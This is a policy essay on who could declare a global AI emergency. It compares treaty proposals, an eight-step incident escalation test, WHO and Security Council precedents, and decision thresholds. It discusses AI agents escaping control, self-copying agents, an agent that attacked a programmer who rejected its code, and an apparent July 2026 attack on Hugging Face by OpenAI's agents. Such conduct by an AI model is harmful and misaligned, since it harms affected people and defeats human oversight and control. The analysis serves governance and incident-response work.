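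Naked Capitalism criticised the article for presenting panic, rather than breakdowns that nobody can readily fix, as the real danger. Truby writes that the technical playbook for restoring networks already exists and that a plan to preserve trust and communication is missing. That may be true of an ordinary outage, but the criticism is partly fair because nobody has a tested playbook for agents that copy themselves to new servers.

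Truby's second *TIME* article is about a superintelligent AI that escapes human control. According to the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, he calls for a UN-backed framework with warning signs, crisis triggers, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication and containment. He also asks who could legitimately speak for humanity if governments had to negotiate with such a system.

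*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that countries jointly suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of models and freeze financial flows. It cites the WHO's Emergency Committee as a model. But that committee only advises the Director-General, and neither can halt or freeze anything. The proposed powers are closer to the Security Council's, so the WHO comparison leaves open who would use them.

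### Plans that leave the decision to national authorities

In September 2024, scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In their statement, they asked each state to create an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on tripwires (warning signs that require action) and a global contingency plan. The scientists did not specify who would put the plan into effect.

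Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on much before a crisis, so they want "off-the-shelf" treaties ready for one, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks. They also propose giving AI institutes formal mandates to respond to crises and having each government set the conditions for its own emergency decisions in advance, subject to democratic accountability. Ready-made treaties would save drafting time, but states would still have to sign them. The Chernobyl treaties took five months even though their drafters had earlier texts to work from, so treaties of this kind would probably help more with a second AI emergency than with the first.

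Two existing organisations could act sooner, without waiting for states to reach a consensus. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. The UN's office for digital and emerging technologies could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents.

The 2025 RAND report by Somani and colleagues also divides the work between governments and developers. It focuses on detecting a loss of control, raising the alarm and containing the system, rather than on a single office that would declare an emergency.

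### Treaties and automatic triggers

Two treaty proposals are more definite about who decides. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would let an international network of AI institutes pause the development of a model if its risks were unacceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, published a stricter draft in 2025 that would limit the training of AI systems worldwide. Any member could act on its own, as a last resort, if there were credible evidence that someone was building a superintelligent system in breach of the treaty. Each member would therefore judge the evidence for itself, and two members could reach opposite conclusions.

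Other proposals try to avoid the need for anyone to declare an emergency. SciTechDaily's *Leading AI scientists warn of unleashing risks beyond human control* describes a call for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, and that relax if progress slows. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* suggests something similar for China, whose emergency system has prevention, warning, response and recovery phases. The first two phases still lack concrete mechanisms for AI, so the paper proposes testing models before release and planning precautions for each level of danger. But somebody still has to choose the test, run it and certify the result, and a developer with a model to sell may dispute each of these steps.

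| Proposal | Who would decide | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truby | No declarer named; a UN-based coordinator would convene | Risk of severe cross-border harm beyond one country's capacity | Slower AI services, manual control of infrastructure |
| *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* | Unclear from the WHO model it cites | Extreme-risk scenarios | Joint suspension of experiments, deployment and financial flows |
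| Venice statement | No declarer named; national authorities would coordinate | Agreed tripwires | Global contingency plan |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Each government, with its AI institute | Conditions that each government sets beforehand | National emergency decisions, followed by ready-made treaties |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A network of AI institutes | Unacceptable risk | Pause in development |
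| MIRI draft | Each member state | Credible evidence of a forbidden project | The member's own action, as a last resort |
| Scientists' call reported by SciTechDaily | Nobody, once the rule exists | A capability milestone | Stricter requirements |

### An eight-step test for incidents

An official facing an incident would need more precise criteria than most of these triggers offer. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, set out their flowchart in full. The assessor takes the eight criteria in order and stops at the first one that gives a result:

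1. Was AI a cause? If it clearly was not, discard the incident. If the evidence is weak, keep the incident for now and look for more.
2. Is the system in scope? The framework excludes no field, including military use.
3. Has an AI given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, has someone stolen the weights of a dangerous model, or does the developer lack a confirmed ability to shut its system down? Any of these means "escalate".
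4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If a related incident happened within the past 30 to 90 days, depending on the kind of shared cause, assess the harm of both together.
5. Has the harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. Has the incident caused confirmed harm in at least two countries? If so, escalate. If harm is still spreading across a border, escalate when containing it requires action abroad or when it is irreversible, and otherwise send an alert.
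7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
8. Was this a near miss that could have been severe, and could the same fault affect other systems? If so, send an alert. If not, discard the incident.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its programming agent, Claude Code, against critical infrastructure in several countries. The group behind the campaign was linked to the Chinese state. The agent searched for weaknesses, wrote attack code and extracted data largely by itself, with people stepping in at key points.

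AI was clearly a cause, and the case was in scope. None of the immediate triggers applied, because Anthropic kept control of its model and disrupted the campaign. The researchers found no earlier pattern. They classed the harm as damage to infrastructure and loss of privacy, and rated it 4 because the attackers had compromised critical infrastructure in more than one country. The result was "escalate", so they did not need the last three criteria.

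Another assessor might have rated the harm 3, since spies can copy data without damaging anything. The incident would still have escalated at the sixth criterion, because it had caused harm in more than one country. But this criterion sets no minimum level of harm, so, read literally, it would escalate a fault that cost one customer in France and another in Spain ten euros each.

### The ten test incidents

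| Incident | Deciding point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | Severity | Escalate |
| Grok's sexualised images | Pattern, then harm in 12 or more jurisdictions | Escalate |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Pattern, then irreversible harm across borders | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence's influence campaign | Pattern, then severity | Escalate |
| Russian-linked websites that planted false stories in AI training data | Pattern, then severity | Escalate |
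| Exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Near miss | Alert |
| Agent that published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Hazard that could recur elsewhere | Alert |
| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | No confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Military exclusion | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | AI not a cause | Discard |

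The researchers chose these incidents and applied the framework themselves, working from public accounts and without the time pressure of a real emergency. They wanted a range of difficult cases, so the proportion that escalated can't be used to estimate how often real incidents would. The two Russian cases also overlap, since the second is part of the first.

Three results do not follow clearly from the written rules. The researchers discarded the targeting systems as military, although the framework excludes no field and they had estimated the harm at level 5. They discarded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, but under the first criterion uncertain cases stay open. They also judged that the developer of the agent that attacked the programmer could still intervene, although nobody had identified the operator or the underlying model. A strict reading of the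 rules would give seven escalations, one alert, one discard and one case on hold.

The last of these judgments affects how the framework would apply to the July attack on Hugging Face, which took place after the framework was published. OpenAI did not know until 20 July that the agents were its own, so nobody could have confirmed before then that their developer was able to stop them. A strict assessor would have escalated the attack as soon as it was discovered, while one who gave an unknown developer the benefit of the doubt, as the researchers did, would have had to go on to the later criteria.

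### Four faults in current thresholds

Gomez and colleagues also compared their criteria with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They describe three design faults in such rules, and their shorter paper, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, adds a fourth.

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** SB 53's rule on stolen weights has this fault. A developer can see the theft but not what the thief does with the model.
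- **Judging each event alone.** One fake image may rate only 2 or 3 for severity, but thousands with the same cause can amount to a much larger harm. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm refers to a single incident.
- **Using legal terms that nobody can test quickly.** One EU category of serious incident is an infringement of obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". An engineer on night duty cannot determine that from a server log.
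- **Treating continuous harm as an event.** For harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, the researchers suggest copying financial regulators, who accept that some fraud always occurs and react when losses exceed an agreed level.

The framework doesn't handle the last kind of harm well either. Its severity scale works much better for deaths and financial losses than for distress, and it gives a fake sexual image of a child the same score as one of an adult.

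The researchers do not assign the decision to any institution, but they note that only a central body with data from many companies could look for patterns across different models. Applying their fourth criterion would therefore require creating at least part of a new institution.

### Will states ignore the declaration?

There is little published criticism of the idea of a global authority that could declare an AI emergency, probably because nobody has proposed one in much detail. The US government's rejection of centralised control comes closest. Other objections come from critics of related plans and from experience with other kinds of emergency.

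Nearly every country restricted travel during COVID-19, although the WHO initially advised against it. The two leading AI powers may be even less willing to follow an outside body. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies through international agreements when it can regulate them at home. They add that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training processes. If both countries ignored a declaration, most of the leading models would keep running.

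Wilkinson and colleagues expect a severe crisis to weaken such resistance. It might, but during COVID-19 the United States and China spent months arguing over whether a Security Council resolution should mention the WHO. A better reply is that compliance depends on what countries are asked to do. Keeping borders open meant accepting a risk of infection, whereas ordering developers to preserve and search their logs would be a small burden on a country. Governments other than the developer's could also disconnect servers on their own territory. The objection remains strong against an order to shut down a major model, because only the developer's government can fully enforce such an order.

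### Could rivals use it against each other?

Four of the ten test incidents involve alleged conduct by a state (two by Russia, one by China and one by Israel). An official would appear to be taking sides whether they declared an emergency over one of these or refused to. Governments would also have a commercial motive to press for a declaration about a foreign model, since even a two-week suspension could send customers to its competitors.

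One remedy is to leave blame out of the finding. Gomez and colleagues considered using the intent behind an incident as a criterion but rejected it, because assessors can rarely establish intent early and don't need to know it to decide whether countries should cooperate. The WHO's rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. A declaration could list the affected systems and the signs of an attack without naming a culprit.

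This would work for an intrusion by unknown agents, but less well for a danger from a commercial model, because naming the model in a warning also identifies its maker. The declaring body would then have to hear the company's side and publish its own evidence, and some governments would still call the decision political.

### Are AI events too fast, or too hard to attribute?

A body that waited for certainty before declaring an AI emergency would nearly always be late. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, while the WHO's fastest declaration took 12. The attack's source was also unclear at first, and the source of some AI attacks may never be proven.

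It does not have to wait. Truby would allow a declaration on suspicion, and Gomez and colleagues propose a way to act on the worst case. They use a number, *D*, for the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The assessor estimates *D* separately for four tasks:

- stopping the harm, which an assessor can usually judge within hours;
- regaining control of the system, which takes days or weeks to judge;
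- restoring the technology, which takes weeks or months;
- repairing the effects on society, which may take years to judge.

Suppose a developer has stopped an attack, but someone else still has a copy of the model and nobody can get it back. *D* is near 0 for stopping the harm but 1 for regaining control. Under the framework, *D* is also 1 for the last two tasks, because both depend on control. Assessors base the first decision on the highest value of *D* that fits the early reports, and lower it as they learn more.

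This method is quick, but it will produce false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that escalating on weak evidence can cause needless disruption and reduce confidence in the process. An early declaration should therefore trigger only easily reversed steps, such as preserving records or warning likely targets.

A declaration can also be useful after an attack has ended, because it could prompt a search of every developer's logs, which nobody ordered in July. But no declaration would be fast enough for an AI system that spreads worldwide within an hour, and only automatic defences could help.

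### Companies hold the evidence

In the espionage case, Anthropic built the model, detected the attack, investigated it and published the findings. Outside researchers could not verify the main claims, as Gomez and colleagues point out. They found gaps in the data for nearly all of the ten incidents, most often because developers held the relevant records. They doubt that companies will share those records unless the law requires it.

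National governments can impose such a duty. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes named contacts at each AI company and at a government agency, with 24-hour emergency phone lines like those American nuclear operators already have to their regulator. The company would report what led to the incident, its effects and what the company had done about them. But the proposal does not say how companies should detect incidents, which was the main problem in July.

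Record-keeping rules would help with this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* gives its highest rating in one category only to countries that have all of the following in place: registration, disclosure, logging, auditing and a response to anomalies. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that companies could pool summary data on patterns before anyone builds a full data-sharing system.

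Some evidence also comes from outside the companies. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems, and intelligence agencies and journalists exposed the Russian campaign, which had left no signal in any developer's data. A declaring body that accepted reports from such sources could begin to act, as the WHO does when a government fails to report, but it would still need help from a company's government to see the company's internal records.

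### Would dispersed responders do better?

UnHerd (2026) calls attempts to prevent the development of increasingly autonomous AI "futile" and says governments should take the protection of critical infrastructure more seriously. Its examples are a fire at a single electricity substation that closed Heathrow Airport and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Jess Whittlestone and Tommy Shaffer of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, cited in *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, also expect that powerful models could spread widely within a few years. They recommend a broad range of measures to anticipate, prevent, prepare for and respond to this.

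Both arguments suggest that money and political effort may be better spent on something other than an emergency declarer, although neither was directed at that idea. A hospital that can operate without its network is safer whether an AI agent or a fire takes the network down, and whether or not anyone declares an emergency. Dispersed responders can also start at once, as they did against WannaCry. A central office might slow them down if officials waited for its finding before acting.

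The best reply is that a declaring body would do a different job from responders. Responders can repair a hospital's computers, but they cannot require a developer in another country to check whether its agents caused the damage. Each organisation that Chatham House mentions would see only part of a large event. If the same agents disrupted stock exchanges and ambulance services, financial regulators and health ministries could spend days on what looked like separate problems. A declaring body could connect these problems, but its rules would need to make clear that nobody had to wait for a declaration before helping.

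## What the cases have in common, where they differ, and what follows for AI

Whether AI needs a body that can declare an emergency depends partly on how such bodies and their alternatives have performed elsewhere. The table compares nine mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Who decides, and by what rule | Speed | Consequences | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO declaration | The Director-General, using broad criteria and expert advice | 12 to 350 days from first notice | Non-binding recommendations | In 2014 officials worried about angering African governments |
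| Nuclear conventions | The state responsible for the accident must notify; any party may ask for help | "Forthwith", with no deadline in hours | Information, and help that others may refuse | No state admitted the 2017 ruthenium release |
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 members, if no permanent member vetoes | The same day to 153 days | Can bind all UN members | In 2020 a dispute over naming the WHO lasted months |
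| Article 99 letter | The Secretary-General alone | A Council vote within two days in 1960 and 2023 | A Council meeting | A likely veto is a reason not to write |
| Space Charter | An authorised user asks; an operator checks the form | About two hours to handle a request, often days for a map | Free satellite images | Little, partly because the Charter excludes war |
| Computer emergency response teams | Each team for itself | Public alerts the same day for WannaCry | Advice and shared findings | FIRST suspended Huawei and Russian teams |
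| IEA oil sharing | The Secretariat, unless governments vote to stop it | At most eight days to decide; never used | Members must cut consumption and share oil | Governments prefer looser releases |
| US–China AI channel | Either government; no published trigger | Unknown | A warning | The two governments describe its subject differently |
| US order on two Anthropic models | One government department | About 90 minutes to comply | Users worldwide lost access | The department set no criteria for repeating it |

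### How much evidence supports each pattern

Mechanisms that require little of others start fastest. More events support this pattern than any other, with 85 activations of the Space Charter in 2024 alone. The WHO is slower even though its recommendations aren't binding, because officials know that airlines and trading partners will react to a declaration anyway. Measures that require more of others can also be fast when nobody with a veto objects, as when the Security Council acted on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait.

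Governments often disregard advice that exposes them to risk. The evidence covers 187 countries in one Ebola epidemic and nearly every country during COVID-19, but all of it is about travel advice. It may not apply to requests that are easier to meet, such as preserving computer records.

Those who learn of an event first are often slow to tell others. Chernobyl, SARS and the Medicare portal intrusion come from three different fields, so the problem probably isn't specific to one field. But prompt reports attract less attention, so famous cases make delay look more common than it is.

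The evidence against exact numerical triggers comes from only three instruments: the IEA's unused sharing system, the pandemic bonds that paid late, and the vaccine contracts that took effect for a mild pandemic.

Evidence about politics is even more limited. The WHO's internal emails from 2014 and the Council's dispute in 2020 show fairly directly that political interests delayed a decision, but two cases are too few to show which design best limits political influence. There is even less evidence on whether an earlier declaration saves lives, beyond the imperfect comparison between Congo and Uganda in 2026.

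### How certain a declarer should be

A declarer rarely knows at first whether an emergency is real. Suppose a false alarm costs *C*, and acting at once on a real emergency saves *L* after subtracting the cost of the response. If *p* is the probability that the emergency is real, declaring has an expected saving of *p* × *L* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. The saving is larger when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

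A light alert that asks developers to search their logs might do 1 unit of harm if it is false. If *L* = 19, the threshold for sending it is then 1/20, or 5 per cent. Suspending a popular model might do 19 units of harm if nothing was wrong, so officials should wait until the probability passes 19/38, or 50 per cent. Light alerts issued just above their threshold will be false about 19 times in 20 but still worth sending.

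A body whose declarations have heavy consequences therefore needs a high threshold, and it will declare some real emergencies late. If its declarations have lighter consequences, it can declare earlier.

Other fields use the same rule. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply it to Aesop's fable. Responding to the boy takes six villagers an hour each and costs the village $60, while a wolf that takes three sheep costs it $600, so the boy should cry wolf when the chance of a wolf exceeds 10 per cent. Their formula divides the cost of responding by the whole loss, 60/600. The formula above uses the net saving of $540 instead and gives the same answer, 60/(60 + 540).

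In medicine, the rule comes from Pauker and Kassirer. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues explain in *The threshold model revisited* (2018), a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula with different letters. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses it to sort cybersecurity alerts. If missing an attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, analysts should escalate an alert when the probability of an attack exceeds about 9 per cent.

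WHO rules also set a lower threshold for the lighter step, although nobody calculated it this way. States must report events that only "may constitute" an emergency, as *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* notes. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* examines the potential emergencies that the WHO posted on a secure website for governments in those years. The WHO declared only one emergency in the same period, over H1N1 influenza.

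### What the formula leaves out

Heavier measures may also save more. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, describe flood warnings for an imaginary town:

| River height | Effect | Cost of a missed flood compared with a false alarm | Threshold for warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3 metres | A low causeway floods | The same | 50% |
| Over 4 metres | The primary school closes | 3 times | 25% |
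| Over 6 metres | Water cuts off a third of the town | 4 times | 20% |

The gravest flood warning requires the lowest probability, because as floods become more severe, the harm from missing one grows faster than the harm from a false alarm. Similarly, if suspending an AI model needlessly did 19 units of harm, but suspending it when the threat was real prevented a net 361, officials should suspend it once the threat is 5 per cent likely. Such a low threshold could be right for a model that is helping someone build a biological weapon, but is less likely to be right for one that spies are using to copy files.

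False alarms also reduce a warning system's credibility. Roulston and Smith modelled this by assuming that people obey fewer warnings when the threshold is lower. In their simplest version, a system that warns when the probability is 30 per cent or higher gets 30 per cent compliance, and forecasts of every probability are equally common. With the AI figures above, this raises the best threshold from 5 to 58 per cent for the light alert and from 50 to 67 per cent for the heavy one. At the time, Britain's Met Office used a 60 per cent threshold for early warnings of severe weather, which is hard to justify without some effect of this kind.

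This is a strong assumption for AI, because a developer with a legal duty to answer alerts cannot start ignoring them as a villager can. Roulston and Smith also found that when likely events are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces costs by less than 5 per cent. They say the true relationship between thresholds and compliance is poorly understood.

States also bear losses unequally. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) warns that its threshold for closing a bridge holds only for the costs it assumes, which vary by region. The differences between countries could be much larger. Suppose that if an American model were wrongly suspended, the United States would lose 18 units and everyone else 1, while suspending it in a real emergency would save the United States 1 and everyone else 18. The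 threshold for suspension would then be a 50 per cent probability of a real emergency for the world as a whole, about 95 per cent for the United States alone and about 5 per cent for the others. At 70 per cent, the United States would want to wait and everyone else would want to act, even if they agreed on the evidence. Compensation for a mistaken suspension would bring the two thresholds closer.

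A declarer can also be early without being wrong. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) presents a model, based on Pearl Harbor, that treats every false alert as merely premature. That assumption fits a stolen AI model, which is dangerous even if no one has misused it yet, but not an ordinary power cut that officials mistook for an attack. The paper's model also shows a risk in alerts that impose little burden. If decision-makers ignored any burden below a certain level, an analyst would have an incentive to issue the gravest alert that stayed under it. The sender of an AI alert should therefore have to give reasons, even when the alert imposes little burden.

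The hardest number to obtain is *p*. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened, but there have been too few AI emergencies to do the same. Even doctors have seldom used the formula, according to Djulbegovic and colleagues, because its thresholds look implausible next to normal practice. For AI, the formula is more useful for comparing measures than for deciding a particular case.

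### Seven possible declarers

**The UN Secretary-General** can send an Article 99 letter without anyone's consent, as Hammarskjöld did over the Congo, but the letter only leads to a Security Council meeting. Guterres did not send one for COVID-19, and in 2024 governments rejected his proposal for an emergency platform.

**The Security Council** is the only candidate that can bind every state, and its 2014 finding on Ebola shows that it can declare a threat to peace without blaming anyone. But the United States and China could each veto measures against their own companies.

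**The head of a technical body with expert advisers** could declare an emergency, as at the WHO, where this model has produced nine declarations. A single official can be decisive, as Tedros was when he overruled a majority of his experts in 2022 and acted before they had met in 2026, but can also be timid, as the delay over Ebola in 2014 shows. No technical body for AI has a comparable mandate, and building one would take years.

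**A network of AI institutes** already exists and has the technical skill. Response teams shared findings on WannaCry within a day, so a network of equals can be quick, but those teams never had to agree on a finding. The IEA's members can reach a joint decision within days because a treaty gives them deadlines and voting rules, and the institutes have neither.

**Any one authorised state** could start a response under an AI agreement modelled on the Space Charter. The Charter's members approved almost every request in 2024, but those requests oblige nobody to act. A power to suspend a foreign company's model at one state's request would be much easier to abuse, and the American order of June 2026 shows how much disruption one government can cause.

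**The United States and China together** have authority over most of the leading developers, so a joint declaration would probably get results. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted mutual duties on nuclear accidents in 1971, which shows that rivals can agree to such duties. But each government would have a veto, and other countries that were harmed, as Australia was in June, would have no say.

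**An automatic trigger** isn't subject to lobbying or fear, but the three numerical triggers in other fields performed poorly. How well one works depends on the numbers chosen. Gomez and colleagues point to EU rules for financial firms, which use measurable limits such as a failure that lasts more than 24 hours or affects more than 100,000 clients. California's SB 53 sets far higher limits for catastrophic harm, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over US$1 billion in damage. A breach that harmed 10,000 people psychologically would fall below both of California's limits.

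None of the seven suits every task. A single state's request works well for getting help, and an automatic trigger might work for a small step such as preserving logs. For a public finding with heavier consequences, the technical head has the best record, mainly because the others have failed to act or never tried. The Security Council would still be needed if a government refused to stop a system on its own territory.

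### The July 2026 intrusion under three designs

The attack on Hugging Face can be used to test these options. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives 8 July as the start of the main attack, based on OpenAI's report. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) dates the first trace Hugging Face recovered to 02:28 UTC on 9 July. That was still the evening of 8 July in California, so the two dates may refer to the same moment.

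The three designs are a network that responds to requests, a technical head whose findings activate national powers like those in the model clause, and the Security Council. The table's second column contains known facts. Everything to its right is supposition, based on the assumptions that each body was ready and that Hugging Face contacted the first two as soon as it had cut off the agents.

| July | Known | Request network | Technical head | Security Council |
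|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–12 | The attack begins; agents enter Hugging Face's main systems on the 11th | No request yet | No report yet | No action |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off access | Sends signs of the attack to developers and hosting companies | Calls expert advisers | No action, since a company cannot call a meeting |
| 14–15 | Hugging Face has not yet gone public | Hosting companies trace the route; OpenAI may find matching traffic | Advisers meet | No action |
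| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Warns other possible targets | Publishes a finding, if the criteria are met | A member may ask for a meeting |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | Search continues | American officials consider the finding | May meet, without a known culprit |
| 18 | OpenAI staff begin to see signs over this weekend | Search continues | American officials order developers to search their logs | May discuss preserving records |
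| 19–20 | An internal alert on the 19th; on the 20th OpenAI finds that its agents were responsible | OpenAI may already have known for days | Other developers are still searching | The United States now has a reason to veto strong measures |
| 21 | OpenAI admits responsibility publicly | Helps other affected services | Decides whether the finding is still necessary | Probably leaves the matter to Washington |

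None of the designs would have prevented the intrusion, because it was over before anyone outside could respond. The network might have identified the agents up to five days sooner, though that estimate is optimistic because the evidence did not point directly to OpenAI. The agents had operated from a customer's unsecured service on another company's platform, Modal Labs, and had broken into accounts on four services in all (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). Developers alone could not have traced them, so the network would have needed hosting companies as members too. But OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have led to a quicker response, and a request would have given its staff a reason to look for them.

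The technical head relies on the model clause, so it would have saved at most the same two days. At the pace of the WHO's fastest declaration, the finding would have come on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's admission. The incident might also have failed to meet the criteria. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, which is hard to describe as serious harm in more than one country. The attacker was still unidentified, and Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used. This evidence would easily have justified a light alert at 5 per cent, but probably not a suspension at 50 per cent.

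The technical head's advantage would have been the power to make every major developer search its records, including those that showed the Medicare portal intrusion.

A reporting deadline would have made little difference. The EU's code of practice allows five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). If the five days had started when OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, the deadline would have been 25 July, but OpenAI had already gone public on 21 July.

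### Separate levels for alert, assistance and binding measures

The July test suggests that AI needs more than one level of emergency, because a single declaration would have been either too weak to compel anyone or too drastic to issue in time.

Public health experts disagree about whether to have alerts below a full emergency declaration. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *To tier or not to tier*, think governments were right to reject an alert below a PHEIC. They argue that the WHO already warns governments informally and that a new label would not make anyone send money or supplies. *From PHEIC to PHECs* proposes lower alerts for Africa that would release funds, technical support and supplies before a full declaration. Both can be right, since the African alerts would come with money and the rejected WHO alert would have been only advice. Each AI alert level should therefore trigger a specific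 action.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* matches types of incident to proportionate responses, but does not cover how to detect or verify an incident, which officials would have to do before choosing a response. The scheme below starts from who is asking and what they want. The percentages in it come from the worked example and are only illustrative.

| Level | Who starts it | Condition | What follows | Who ends it |
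|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Any authorised state, AI institute or response team | A credible risk to others, perhaps 5% | Developers and likely targets check their systems | The sender; otherwise it lapses after seven days |
| Assistance | The affected country or organisation | A request | Specialists, data and access to models | Whoever asked for help |
| Binding measures | The technical head makes a finding, and national ministers confirm it | Serious harm in more than one country, and a probability of perhaps 50% | Orders to search, suspend or block, under national law | Parliament, by not extending the 14-day limit; or the technical head, by withdrawing the finding |

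The levels need not come in order. A hospital under attack should get assistance without waiting for an alert, and a stolen model might justify binding measures before anyone asks for help. A sender should also be able to issue an alert without admitting fault, as companies already can when they report incidents under the EU code.

The amended WHO rules tie a pandemic emergency to the PHEIC beneath it. The levels of an AI emergency should be able to end separately, because suspending a model costs far more each day than watching for its copies. Once the developer has fixed the model, ministers should lift the suspension even if the alert continues.

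Two bodies that can declare an emergency may also disagree about when it is over. In September 2025 the WHO ended its mpox emergency while Africa CDC kept watching outbreaks that were still growing in several countries. This caused no legal conflict because neither body could bind anyone. If AI measures were binding, national laws would have to name one body whose finding counts.

Some AI dangers have no clear end. If nobody can recover a stolen model, the technical head could truthfully renew the finding for years, as the WHO has done with polio. A limit on the number of renewals, perhaps three, would force governments to put any lasting restrictions into ordinary law.
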